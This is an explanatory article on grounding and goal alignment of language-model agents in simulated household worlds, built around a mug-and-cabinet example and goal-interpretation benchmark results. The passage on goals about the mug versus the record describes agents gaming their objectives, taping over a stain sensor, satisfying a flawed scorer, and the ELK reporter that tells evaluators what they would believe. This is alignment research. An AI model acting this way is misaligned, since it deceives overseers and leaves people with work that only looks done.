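# Grounding and goal alignment of language-model agents in simulated worlds

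## How a language model acts in a simulated world

A language model is a neural network that produces text in reply to text. It becomes an agent, a system that pursues a task by choosing actions, when a surrounding program treats part of its reply as a command and carries it out. In a simulated world, the command goes to a simulator, a program that holds the complete description of a place, such as a kitchen with a mug, a sink and a cabinet. The simulator accepts a fixed set of actions and computes by fixed rules what each action changes. Simulation is useful because experiments with real robots are slow and expensive, and the robots can damage themselves or the room (Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2017, *AI2-THOR*).

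A simulator also stores the facts about the objects in it, so a researcher can check what the agent wrote and did against them. That makes it a good place to test whether a language-model agent acts on the information in its input and whether it works towards what the person giving the task meant. Completing the task is not enough to show either, because an agent can succeed by habit without using its input, and it can read its input correctly and then do something nobody wanted.

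Five worlds recur in research on these questions:

- VirtualHome is a set of furnished 3D homes in which an animated character carries out short programs of household steps, and Puig, Ra and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *VirtualHome*.
- BEHAVIOR is a collection of household activities for simulated robots, 100 of them in *BEHAVIOR* (2021) and 1,000 in the successor that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *BEHAVIOR-1K*.
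- AI2-THOR, the simulator of Kolve and colleagues, consists of near-photorealistic rooms whose objects an agent can pick up, open, slice or switch on.
- MiniGrid, which Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues (2023) document in *Minigrid & Miniworld*, is a flat grid of tiles with walls, doors, keys and a written mission.
- ALFWorld, the work of Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, presents the same households twice, as a text game and as a 3D simulation that runs on AI2-THOR.

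### A mug, a sink and a cabinet

Suppose a person gives the instruction "put a clean mug in the cabinet". The kitchen has a dirty mug on a table, a closed cabinet and a working sink. The full true description of the world at one moment is its state, s. Here the state fits into a short record in JSON, a common text format that stores data as named fields:

```json
{
  "agent": {"holding": null},
  "objects": [
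    {"id": "mug_1", "clean": false, "on": "table_1"},
    {"id": "table_1"},
    {"id": "cabinet_1", "open": false},
    {"id": "sink_1", "working": true}
  ]
}
```

All four objects are within the agent's reach, so it doesn't have to walk to complete the task, and in this kitchen it can open a cabinet without a free hand.

Before a program can check for success, someone has to turn the instruction into goal predicates, which are conditions on the state that a program can test. This task has two goal predicates, clean(mug_1) and inside(mug_1, cabinet_1). The agent can satisfy them by grabbing the mug, washing it at the sink, opening the cabinet, and putting the mug in, in that order.

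The instruction doesn't include the sink or the cabinet door. People routinely leave out such steps in conversation. Puig and colleagues give the example "Switch on the television, and watch it from the sofa", which omits picking up the remote control and sitting down. They therefore asked their annotators to write out every step, including those any human listener would fill in. A language-model agent usually gets the short version and has to work out the missing steps.

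### The loop

At each turn, a program between the simulator and the model converts the simulator's current state, or the part the agent may see, into an observation, o, and writes it into the prompt (the text the model receives). The prompt also contains the instruction and usually a list of permitted actions. For ALFWorld, *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) gives a prompt that casts the model as a home robot and lists ten skills, including going to an object, taking it, opening it and cleaning it with another object. The model may reply only with a skill, written after the word "Action:".

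The model then names an action. In the mug task, a good first reply is grab(mug_1). Some set-ups also collect an explanation. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires the model to write out its reasoning in ordinary language and give a function call at every step. The simulator executes only the call, so sensible reasoning doesn't correct a wrong call.

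Next, the simulator either executes the action, which changes part of the state, or rejects it, which leaves the state as it was. In the text version of ALFWorld, the state is a set of facts such as in(mug, microwave) and closed(microwave), and the action "open microwave" replaces the second fact with open(microwave). According to AI2-THOR's *environment state* documentation, a failed action does not change the state, and the simulator returns a record of whether the last action succeeded, with a message about the cause of any failure. Other worlds return less information. ALFWorld prints "Nothing happens" both when an action fails and when it changes nothing, and in MiniGrid, trying to pick up something that is not there has no effect.

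The next observation goes into the prompt, and the cycle repeats. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, it ends when the agent calls a function named finish_task or time runs out. ALFWorld's text game prints "You won!" as soon as the goal is met, so the agent does not have to judge whether it has finished.

Last, a program called the scorer tests the final state against the goal predicates. In BEHAVIOR, for example, activities have initial and goal conditions written in predicate logic, a formal notation for facts about objects. Laypeople supplied many of these definitions. The simulator uses an object's position, joints and properties such as temperature to determine whether, for instance, the food is cooked and on top of a plate. Li, Zhang and colleagues note that many different physical arrangements can satisfy conditions of this kind. The mug can be anywhere in the cabinet, and the cabinet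 door can stay open because neither goal predicate covers it.

Some scorers give partial credit. Shridhar and colleagues describe one that splits "put a hot potato on the countertop" into three conditions: some object is hot, a potato is on the countertop, and a hot potato is on the countertop. An agent that puts a cold potato there earns a third of the score. When the order of events matters as well as the outcome, researchers can write the goal in linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on sequences of states.

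The whole loop fits into three short formulas:

- o_t = Ω(s_t)
- a_t = π(instruction, o_0, a_0, …, o_t)
- s_{t+1} = M(s_t, a_t)

Here t counts the steps and a_t is the action at step t. The observation function Ω determines what the agent sees of the state. The policy π is the language model together with its prompt, which may include all or only some of the earlier observations and actions. The transition function M contains the rules of the world. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines M as deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. When the simulator rejects an action, M returns the current state unchanged.

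### Preconditions

An action succeeds only if certain facts hold beforehand. These facts are its preconditions. In the mug kitchen they are as follows.

| Action | What must hold before | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| grab(mug_1) | the agent's hand is empty | the agent holds the mug; the mug leaves the table |
| wash(mug_1, sink_1) | the agent holds the mug; the sink works | the mug becomes clean |
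| open(cabinet_1) | the cabinet is closed | the cabinet becomes open |
| put(mug_1, cabinet_1) | the agent holds the mug; the cabinet is open | the mug is inside; the hand becomes empty |

The table also allows the agent to open the cabinet first and then grab, wash and put, but it could not put before opening. If one rule changed so that opening needed a free hand, the original plan would fail at the third action, because the agent would be standing at the cabinet with the mug in its hand. The instruction would be worded the same under either rule, so a model has to find out whether opening needs a free hand from the rules, from its general knowledge or from a rejected action.

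Prompts vary in how much they tell the model about an action's preconditions and effects. Zhang and colleagues include them for every action. If a prompt lists only skill names, the model has to infer them. Even a careful list can be incomplete, because the simulated physics adds further conditions. According to AI2-THOR's *object state changes* page, if a door hits another object while swinging, the action fails and the door returns to its last position.

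### Forms of input

Structured input is an observation given as organised data rather than free prose or raw images. It comes in several forms, which represent the same kitchen quite differently.

The JSON record above is an object list. Each object has an entry with its properties, and a relation appears as a field that contains another object's identifier, so mug_1 has table_1 in its "on" field. Records from actual simulators are much longer. AI2-THOR's entry for a single object can include its position, mass, materials, temperature and container. It can also include a degree of openness from 0 to 1 and a yes-or-no field for "open". The yes-or-no field is false only when the degree is exactly 0, so a slightly open door counts as open.

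A graph represents objects as nodes and the relations between them as labelled links. Li, Zhao and colleagues similarly define a state as a pair ⟨U, F⟩, where U is the set of objects and F is a set of features that are true or false of one or more objects. In the mug kitchen, U contains the mug, the table, the cabinet and the sink. The features on(mug_1, table_1) and working(sink_1) are true, while clean(mug_1) and open(cabinet_1) are false. The goal predicates use the same vocabulary, so a program can compare goal and state directly.

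A text grid shows positions by layout. MiniGrid's own observation is a picture-like array, but a program can print it as characters:

```
# # # # # # #
# . . # . . #
# A . D . G #
# K . # . . #
# # # # # # #
```

A is the agent, K a yellow key, D a locked yellow door, G the goal square and # a wall. The legend has to include the colours because a key opens a door of its own colour, as *Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives* (2019) explains. The grid doesn't show which way the agent faces, so MiniGrid gives the direction as a separate number. Grids work well for questions about distance and route, but they are awkward for representing a mug on a table because a MiniGrid tile holds at most one object, as *BabyAI* (2018) explains.

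Some models receive both images and object data. Zhang and colleagues give the model three camera views, to the left, straight ahead and to the right, plus a JSON description with each object's identifier, name, colour, position and type. The images and the data can disagree. In AI2-THOR, an object counts as "visible" only if it is in the camera's view, within a set distance (1.5 metres by default) and in the path of a ray from the camera. A mug across the room can therefore appear in the picture while the data marks it as not visible. An object can also be marked visible when the agent can't interact with it, such as a sponge behind a glass shower door.

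### What the agent can and cannot see

Under full observability, the observation contains everything in the state that bears on the task. Under partial observability, some of this is missing, and the agent has to look around and remember what it has seen. The experimenter often chooses between the two. AI2-THOR's record describes the scene's interactable objects whether or not the agent can see them, so a researcher may give the agent the whole record or only the entries marked "visible". MiniGrid can likewise show the whole grid or only the tiles near the agent.

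One of ALFWorld's sample games shows partial observability. The task is to put a clean cloth in the bathtub basin. The opening text lists the drawers, the countertop and the sinks, but no cloth. The agent opens a drawer, finds a candle, closes the drawer and goes to the countertop, where it finds two cloths. It takes one, cleans it at the sink and puts it in the basin. Opening the drawer didn't help, but it was reasonable given what the agent had seen so far, so it is fairer to judge an agent's reading against the observation o it received than against the state s, which it may never have seen.

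An observation can also be wrong. In the 3D version of ALFWorld, a separate image-recognition program looks at each camera frame and writes a sentence such as "On table 1, you see a mug 1". If the program misses the mug, its description leaves the mug out, and the text agent may search the drawers while the mug sits in plain view. Someone who saw only the failed task could not tell whether the agent reasoned badly, the description was wrong, or the fault lay in the controller that turns "go to the sink" into individual movements.

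The text version rules out two of these possible causes. Its engine writes the description directly from the facts in the state, and a command such as "clean cloth 1 with sinkbasin 1" takes effect in one step. If the description includes a mug on the table and the agent behaves as though it were not there, the fault lies in how the agent read, remembered or reasoned. Much of the evidence on interpretation can therefore come from worlds without pictures, although such a test does not show whether the same agent would recognise a mug in a photograph.

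### Grounded and goal-aligned behaviour

An agent's behaviour is grounded if it refers only to what is in the world and changes when the relevant facts of the world change. It is goal-aligned if it serves the goal the instructing person meant, rather than whatever a scorer rewards. This definition of grounding covers only behaviour and does not settle the older dispute over whether text can give words their meaning.

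An agent can be grounded without being goal-aligned. Suppose the person who wrote the scorer forgot about cleanliness, so it tests only inside(mug_1, cabinet_1), and the agent has learned to pass the test with as few actions as possible. The agent grabs the dirty mug, opens the cabinet because the record lists it as closed, and puts the mug in. If the cabinet had been open, the agent would have skipped opening it. The agent has used the data accurately throughout and the scorer reports success, but the person finds a dirty mug among the clean ones.

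An agent can also have the right goal but choose an action that is impossible in its scene. For example, a person wants a clean mug in the cabinet, and the agent pursues that goal by calling wash(mug_1, dishwasher_1). Most kitchens in the text it was trained on may well have had a dishwasher, but this one doesn't, so the simulator rejects the call. The call is a hallucination, which here means output that mentions objects or states absent from the supplied scene.

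A harder case is an agent that replies grab, wash, open, put to every task about mugs and cabinets. In the kitchen above, all four actions succeed and the person is content. But if one field of the record is changed so that the sink no longer works, the agent still tries to wash the mug there. It succeeded in the original kitchen because its fixed recipe happened to fit. Faithful interpretation requires that the agent's working picture of the state and the goal match the input it received, and that its actions depend on that picture. An agent that correctly writes "the cabinet is closed" in its reasoning meets only the first half of that condition if it would have called open(cabinet_1) regardless of what was in the record.

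## What it means for an agent to be grounded in a simulated world

Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades about whether a system that handles only symbols can mean anything by them. An agent that reads a JSON record and replies grab(mug_1) looks like such a system, so the argument affects what a test in a simulated kitchen can establish. Part of the argument is over terminology. For alignment, it matters more whether the agent's goal concerns the mug or only the record of the mug.

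### The dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains characters using other characters, so the learner never reaches anything the characters are about. Reading all of Chinese literature wouldn't help either. Harnad thought that a purely symbolic program, which manipulates tokens by explicit rules that depend only on their shape, is in the same position. People can read its output as being about horses, but the meaning comes from the readers, as it does with a printed book.

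Harnad proposed grounding symbols in sensory input. The system first forms copies of what objects project onto its sensors, which let it tell two inputs apart. It then reduces these copies to the features that distinguish a category, such as horses, from everything else, a job he thought a neural network could learn. The system attaches names to these categories, and other words defined using those names can inherit their grounding. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes could identify a zebra on first sight after learning that it is a horse with stripes. Harnad rejected the shortcut of connecting a camera to a finished symbol system, because picking out the objects that the symbols refer to is most of the problem.

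By this standard, a text-only agent's symbol mug_1 is ungrounded, however well the agent plans, because the record connects it only to other strings, table_1 and "clean". But Harnad limited the grounding problem to models of the mind, and wrote that an AI program that performs well enough does not need intrinsic meaning. He also proposed a behavioural test of whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe all the things its symbols refer to.

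It is unclear how to apply that test to mug_1, which has no appearance or weight in a text world. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) points out that Harnad's definition concerns only reference to physical reality, which is narrower than the question of how symbols can be about anything at all. Under Harnad's definition, even an agent with simulated cameras couldn't ground mug_1, because there is no physical mug. If grounding includes other kinds of reference, the name can refer to an entry in the simulator's memory.

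*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still teaches Harnad's argument and concludes that text, like other symbols, is ungrounded. Other works disagree, including *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015), which calls the symbol grounding problem ill-posed because it inherits the assumption that intelligence rests on a designed symbol system.

### The octopus

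Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. A model trained only to predict text sees many examples of e but none of i, so in their view it has too little information to learn the relation.

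Bender and Koller illustrate the limits of learning from text alone with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns of the messages, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the speakers. It handles small talk well, but when the other speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only reply with a stock compliment. When she asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it can't help. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models do much better on such requests. This weakens the example but does not refute the argument, because those models are trained on human ratings and task outcomes as well as text.

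Bender and Koller's example of Java, a programming language, is closer to the kitchen. A model trained only on Java code, without inputs or outputs, has no information about what running the code does. Colleagues objected that public code includes unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with its expected outputs. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner able to interpret those tests would have partial grounding.

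"Climbing towards NLU" allows communicative intents to be about abstract worlds, such as bank accounts and computer file systems, so they can also be about a simulated mug. The meaning of put(mug_1, cabinet_1) is the change it makes to the state, much like the meaning of a line of code. A transcript that pairs each action with the next observation serves the same purpose as a unit test. A model trained on such transcripts therefore has more than form to learn from, unlike a model trained only on prose about kitchens. The paper's argument concerns training, however, and doesn't address how much a model can learn from a transcript in its prompt.

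### Vectors and interaction

Harnad aimed his argument at programs that follow explicit symbolic rules, but language models compute with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that the same difficulty arises for these models, since nothing about a vector makes it refer to a mug. They distinguish five things that people call grounding: reference to objects, links to perception and movement, relations among words, mutual understanding between speakers, and connection to a store of facts. They consider reference the central one.

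On their account, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and a history of learning or selection gave it the function of carrying that information. Text carries traces of the world because people in the world wrote it, and fine-tuning on human ratings can reward a model for getting facts about the world right. They conclude that some language models may already refer to things, and that a body or a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. In the kitchen example, part of the model's activity would refer to mug_1 if it varied with the facts about the mug and training had favoured it for doing so, which rules out accidental correlations.

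In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta and colleagues (2023) use a more practical notion, which they call functional grounding. A model is functionally grounded to the extent that its handling of symbols fits the dynamics of its environment, so that it can predict and control what happens there. General knowledge from text may not fit a particular environment, so they let the model act and update it on the results. An agent has a functional grasp of mug_1 if it uses the name as the simulator's rules require, for instance by grabbing the mug before washing it. Researchers can measure this kind of grounding, but success in one kitchen may again come from a fixed sequence of actions, so they have to test the agent in different kitchens.

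| Position | What would ground mug_1 | Open to a text-only agent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harnad | an ability to pick mugs out of sensory input, or a description built from words grounded that way | no |
| Bender and Koller | training data that links the name to something outside language, such as the results of actions | yes, as far as the data go |
| Mollo and Millière | an internal state with the function of carrying information about the mug | yes |
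| Carta and colleagues | use of the name that fits the simulator's rules | yes |

Whether a text-only agent counts as embodied depends mostly on the definition, and people can disagree about the word while expecting the same behavior from the agent. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad distinguishes a Turing test of verbal ability from one that also requires robotic ability. A text-only agent has no body or senses, so it could attempt only the verbal test. It does occupy a place in a world in a weaker sense, because its actions change the world's state and that state restricts what it can do next.

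Some of the disagreement leads to different expectations. Harnad predicted that ungrounded programs would fail absurdly in situations their programmers hadn't foreseen, like a scene-describing program that turns out not to "know" that a phone still exists after the caller hangs up and leaves the room. Mollo and Millière's account gives no reason to expect such failures merely because a model lacks senses. It is also unclear whether practice with mug_1 in a text game would help an agent with a photograph of a mug. And if Bender and Koller are right, more prose won't make up for missing interaction data. Experiments can address all of these issues, but they can't settle whether competent use of mug_1 deserves to be called meaning.

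### A goal about the mug and a goal about the record

None of these accounts of grounding specifies what the agent is trying to bring about. Suppose one agent has the goal that the mug is clean and in the cabinet, which concerns the state s, and another has the goal that the record lists it as clean and in the cabinet, which concerns the observation o. In the kitchen example so far, the simulator copies the facts into the record without error, so any sequence of actions that achieves one goal also achieves the other. We therefore cannot tell the agents apart by watching them.

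Suppose the record now gets its information from a small stain sensor on the mug, and the simulator writes the sensor's reading into the "clean" field. While the sensor works, nothing else changes. But if it has jammed on "clean" while the mug is dirty, and the agents have no other information, both put the dirty mug away. The agent with the goal about the mug has then made an honest mistake. The two agents act differently only if the observation also contains evidence of the fault, such as a note that someone has just drunk coffee from the mug. The agent with the goal about the mug then washes it, but the other agent skips the washing because it already has the reading it needs.

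*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) gives a similar example of a weather-reporting AI whose wind gauge is stuck at "no wind". If the developers check its answers against another station, a sufficiently capable system stops repeating the gauge's reading and infers the wind from its other measurements and general expectations.

The difference is starker when the agent can tamper with the sensor. Suppose the sink is broken and the agent has one more action, tape(sensor_1), which stops the sensor from detecting stains, so the record lists the mug as clean. An agent with the goal about the mug has no plan that works, and the best it can do is leave the mug where it is and report the problem. An agent with the goal about the record tapes the sensor, grabs the mug, opens the cabinet and puts the dirty mug inside. Even if the sink worked, this agent would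 have no reason to prefer washing to taping, because each takes one action.

A researcher can catch this in a simulation, because the simulator stores s and the scorer can test the mug itself. The owner of a real kitchen has only sensors and eyes. Training on the unmodified kitchen doesn't help, since both agents would get full scores there whether the scorer tested s or o. Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity: two objectives make the same behaviour optimal under all training conditions but different behaviour optimal elsewhere.

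### The pointers problem

Giving the agent a goal about the world instead of its sensors would address this problem, but John Wentworth explains in *The Pointers Problem* why that is hard to do. He imagines an AI that tries to learn a person's values by asking them to rank possible worlds from pictures. The person ranks a world low when the pictures include mass graves but misses atrocities that the pictures leave out. The AI may then learn that the person prefers atrocities to stay out of the news. Similarly, a household agent might learn that people like dirty mugs to be hidden at the back of the cabinet.

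When a person cares how things actually are, an AI should try to improve those things, not the person's estimate of them. But people care largely about latent variables, such as trees and other people's happiness, which they infer and do not observe directly. These variables belong to the person's model of the world, and some, like the happiness of ghosts in Wentworth's example, have no counterpart outside it. An AI that adopts the person's model may predict badly, but a better model may have no variable that matches what the person values. The problem is to find which things in the world, if any, the person's variables refer to.

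In the simulated kitchen, the designer has already linked the word "clean" to a fact. Cleanliness is a single true-or-false value in the state s, and the instruction uses the same word for it. A real mug can have invisible soap residue, or a permanent stain that bothers one person and not another, and no field records whether it is clean. A simulated test can therefore show whether an agent tracks a labelled fact, but it gives little evidence about whether the agent would find the right fact without a label.

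In a reply to *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski agreed with its diagnosis but objected to imposing a translation between the AI's model of the world and the person's from outside. If an AI believes the moon is made of blue cheese and the person doesn't trust that belief, the AI can make plans the person has no reason to trust, even if it has their values exactly right. Demski therefore wants an AI to learn both what people value and what they would, on reflection, want it to believe. Wentworth was more hopeful about a general method for matching variables between the models, provided it could flag cases such as ghosts, where no match exists.

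A capable language model will probably know very well what people mean by "clean", but training may still give it a goal about something else. An agent that tapes over the sensor may accurately represent the mug as dirty, since the tape is useful only because the mug is dirty.

### Asking the agent

If the agent has that information, someone could try to get it by asking. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A learned predictor uses camera footage and a candidate series of actions to predict the footage that would follow. The system carries out the actions whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. Extra cameras make tampering harder, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu don't want to rely on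 staying ahead of a system that searches for ways around them.

To predict what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must in some way represent the tampering. The proposal is therefore to train a second output, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using cases simple enough for people to label correctly. Two different reporters would get all of those cases right. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's own representation of events into human terms, while the "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the footage. If asked whether the mug with the taped sensor is clean, the direct translator would answer no, but the human simulator would answer yes because anyone reading the record would think so. If people mislabel some of the training cases, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces their mistakes.

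Christiano and colleagues try to collect data that would separate the two, and find a counterexample each time:

- A trusted person could operate the vault, fool other people and label the results. A reporter that reasons as well as possible with human concepts would still fit those labels, then miss tampering that depends on concepts people lack.
- AI assistants could teach people those concepts, but training the assistants might take far more computation than training the original system.
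- People could adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but that model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond.

The last difficulty is close to the pointers problem. The standard for methods is strict, since a single plausible case where a method breaks is enough to fail it. A method that fails could still work on the systems people actually build.

Friedl and colleagues proved theorems about part of this problem. They call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own beliefs. The two coincide for a capable enough agent with enough information, but rewarding answers that an evaluator judges true can still fail to train honesty. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions gives the evaluator's answers instead of its own.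 If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce such an agent, provided the method does not favor some equally capable agents over others. The theorems assume that developers and agent share the same set of variables, so they do not address the pointers problem.

The theorem does not rule out methods that do have a preference, such as those that inspect the agent's internals. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes varying the quality of oversight during training, telling the model which quality applies, and asking in deployment for the behaviour that would suit an ideal evaluator. How a model would extrapolate to an evaluator it did not encounter in training is an open question. A simulator is useful for testing such methods because it supplies the true answer even when the record would fool a person.

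### A working test

Assessing the rest of the evidence on grounding requires a test that doesn't depend on settling the debate about meaning. The test used from here on splits the earlier definition of grounded behaviour into two parts, reference and dependence.

Grounded reference requires the agent to treat as present only what exists in the scene it received, which rules out the earlier call to a missing dishwasher. The agent may still look for something it hasn't seen, so opening a drawer to find a cloth doesn't count as a hallucination.

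For dependence, let A(o) be the set of acceptable next actions given the observation o, the goal and the rules. If observations o and o′ differ in one fact, and A(o) and A(o′) have no action in common, the agent has to act differently in the two cases and choose an acceptable action in each. For example, an agent holding a clean mug should call open(cabinet_1) if the record lists the cabinet as closed, and put(mug_1, cabinet_1) if it lists the cabinet as open. Changing the colour of the table should not affect whether the agent's action is acceptable.

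An agent could pass both parts without understanding mug_1 in Harnad's sense. In a small enough set of kitchens, a lookup table would pass. The agent that tapes the sensor could also pass if A(o) contains whatever suits the record, because everything it refers to exists and its actions follow the record. Detecting that agent requires a sensor that can be wrong, evidence in the observation that the sensor is wrong, and a scorer that checks the mug itself rather than the record.

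## Turning an instruction into a goal that fits the world

The working test above judges whether an action is acceptable for a given goal. But a person gives the agent an instruction, such as "put a clean mug in the cabinet", and the agent has to work out the goal predicates itself. If it gets them wrong, even a flawless plan will achieve the wrong goal. If the kitchen has no mug, the agent has to notice that it can't do what the person asked.

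A success rate for whole tasks doesn't show whether an agent failed because it misread the instruction or because it planned badly. The Embodied Agent Interface, a benchmark that Li and colleagues built on VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, therefore separately tests how well a model turns an instruction into a goal. The model writes a goal, and a program compares it with an annotated one. No agent acts in the simulator during this part.

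### The goal as a formula

Li and colleagues define goal interpretation as a function:

- G: ⟨s_0, l_g⟩ → g

Here s_0 is the initial state, l_g is the instruction in English, and g is a goal in linear temporal logic (LTL). The prompt lists the relevant objects with their initial states, and every action and object state that the simulator supports. The model therefore doesn't have to pick out the mug from all the objects in the room or infer whether the simulator's term is "clean" or "washed".

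The answer has to take a simple form:

- g = a_1 then … then a_k then (p_1 ∧ … ∧ p_ℓ)

Each a is an action the agent must perform, each p is a condition on the final state, and ∧ means "and". The mug task requires no particular action, so its goal is clean(mug_1) ∧ inside(mug_1, cabinet_1). Required actions are for tasks that don't change the final state, such as "pet the cat", so the annotators made touch(cat) part of that task's goal. If the agent should pet the cat before putting the mug away, the goal becomes touch(cat_1) then (clean(mug_1) ∧ inside(mug_1, cabinet_1)).

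A sequence of states and actions satisfies "φ1 then φ2" if there is a step k such that the sequence up to k satisfies φ1 and the part after k satisfies φ2. For example, the plan grab, wash, open, put satisfies the goal clean(mug_1) then inside(mug_1, cabinet_1). The mug becomes clean at step 2 and is in the cabinet at step 4, so k can be 2 or 3. An agent that puts the dirty mug in the cabinet, takes it out, washes it and leaves it by the sink fails, because the mug is never in the cabinet after the wash.

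A condition without "then" counts as satisfied if it holds at any moment in the sequence. By that definition alone, an agent that put the clean mug in the cabinet and then took it out again would succeed. The plan-scoring procedure in the benchmark's appendix avoids this by testing the conditions in the final state. Li and colleagues also left out "globally" and "until", two standard operators of temporal logic, so their goals cannot express a ban that applies throughout a task, such as never putting the mug on the floor.

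Some goals can be met in many ways. If a BEHAVIOR task requires one apple in each jar, and there are two apples and two jars, the agent may pair them either way. Each pairing is a "goal option", and BEHAVIOR tasks have 4,164.4 options on average. A fair comparison has to accept any of them, or a model could lose points for a correct pairing.

### Scoring a predicted goal

The program compares the two goals predicate by predicate. If Ĝ is the set of predicates that the model predicted and G is the annotated set, then:

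- precision: P = |Ĝ ∩ G| / |Ĝ|
- recall: R = |Ĝ ∩ G| / |G|
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision falls when the model adds conditions nobody asked for, and recall falls when it leaves out conditions that belong to the goal. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high.

Suppose the model reads the mug instruction as inside(mug_1, cabinet_1) ∧ open(cabinet_1). It has predicted two predicates, and one of them is in the annotated goal, so P = 1/2. The annotated goal also has two predicates, and the model found one, so R = 1/2 and F1 = 0.50. Other wrong goals score differently:

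| Predicted goal | P | R | F1 | Result if the agent achieves exactly this |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| inside(mug_1, cabinet_1), open(cabinet_1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | a dirty mug in the cabinet, door open |
| inside(mug_1, cabinet_1) | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 | a dirty mug in the cabinet |
| clean(mug_1), inside(mug_1, cabinet_1), open(cabinet_1) | 2/3 | 1 | 0.80 | a clean mug in the cabinet, door open |

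F1 gives every predicate the same weight, whether it concerns a cabinet door or the cleanliness of something a person will drink from.

The F1 score also leaves out some hallucinations. Before scoring, the program removes malformed predictions and those that mention objects or states that the simulator doesn't have, and counts them separately. If a model predicts clean(mug_1) ∧ inside(mug_1, dishwasher_1) in a kitchen without a dishwasher, the program scores only clean(mug_1). Precision is then 1 and F1 is 0.67, the same as if the model had not mentioned the dishwasher. A good F1 score therefore doesn't show that a model avoids inventing objects.

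The annotated goal is one person's reading of the task. For "cleaning sneakers", it requires the shoes to be on the floor. Li and colleagues found that every model they tested omitted this condition. They count the omission as an error and attribute it to people leaving such relations unsaid in conversation. But someone who asks for clean sneakers may be just as happy to find them on a rack. F1 measures agreement with the annotation, so it is evidence of goal alignment only to the extent that the annotation matches what people mean.

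### What models got wrong in 2024

Li and colleagues tested 18 models on 338 VirtualHome instructions and 100 BEHAVIOR tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best F1 on BEHAVIOR, at 82.7%. The best on VirtualHome was only 42.7%, from OpenAI's o1-preview, while the company's GPT-4o scored 36.5%. BEHAVIOR instructions tend to describe the end result closely, such as a modem under a table, while VirtualHome includes tasks as vague as "work", for which the model has to decide what final state counts as success.

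The VirtualHome scores are low mostly because the models listed predicates that weren't in the annotation. GPT-4o found 59.1% of the annotated predicates, but only 26.4% of the predicates it listed were in the annotation. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 69.6% and 21.7%.

Many of the extra conditions are steps on the way to the goal. For "drinking water", models predicted open(freezer), and GPT-4o also listed inside(water, glass). Opening the freezer along the way is reasonable, but making open(freezer) a condition on the final state requires the agent to leave it open. In the mug kitchen, the corresponding mistake is open(cabinet_1).

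Models also followed the wording of an instruction too closely. Given "serve a meal", all of them predicted ontop(chicken, table), as in the everyday phrase "put the chicken on the table". The annotated goal is closer to what people mean, with the chicken on a plate and the plate on the table. A person would fetch a plate without being told, but a program that carries out the predicted goal will put the chicken directly on the table.

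### The rest of the benchmark

The other three modules begin once the goal is fixed:

- In subgoal decomposition, the model lists intermediate states on the way to the goal. To clean a refrigerator, for example, the cloth should first be soaked and then in the agent's hand. A search program looks for actions that connect these states.
- In action sequencing, the model writes the actions itself and the simulator runs them.
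- In transition modelling, the model writes the preconditions and effects of each action, and a planning program tests whether they allow a plan that reaches the goal.

Each module receives annotated inputs, so a model that misreads goals can still score well on planning. Li and colleagues report a 45.2% rate of trajectory feasibility errors, meaning plans that could not run. Missing steps account for 19.5 percentage points of this and additional steps for 14.2. A summary in their appendix gives these three figures as 41.2%, 15.5% and 16.2%. A step is missing if the plan never meets a precondition, as when a seated agent tries to walk without first standing up. A step is additional if its effect already holds, as when the agent tries to open a box that is already open.

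The modules can also run in sequence, so that the model plans for the goal it interpreted. GPT-4o's subgoals led to success in 48.0% of BEHAVIOR tasks with annotated goals and 38.0% with its own. When it wrote actions instead of subgoals, 53.0% of its plans ran to the end with annotated goals and 55.0% with its own. A plan can therefore be just as executable when the model has misread the goal, and a simulator that reports only whether actions succeed will not reveal the mistake.

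### Later results on goal interpretation

These figures are from 2024, and some later systems do much better. *NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the same four modules at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. It had 58 teams. The final scores aren't directly comparable with the 2024 scores because they came from 4,745 instructions that the organisers had kept hidden. The organisers also ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without training it on the task.

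| System | Goal interpretation F1, VirtualHome (%) | Goal interpretation F1, BEHAVIOR (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
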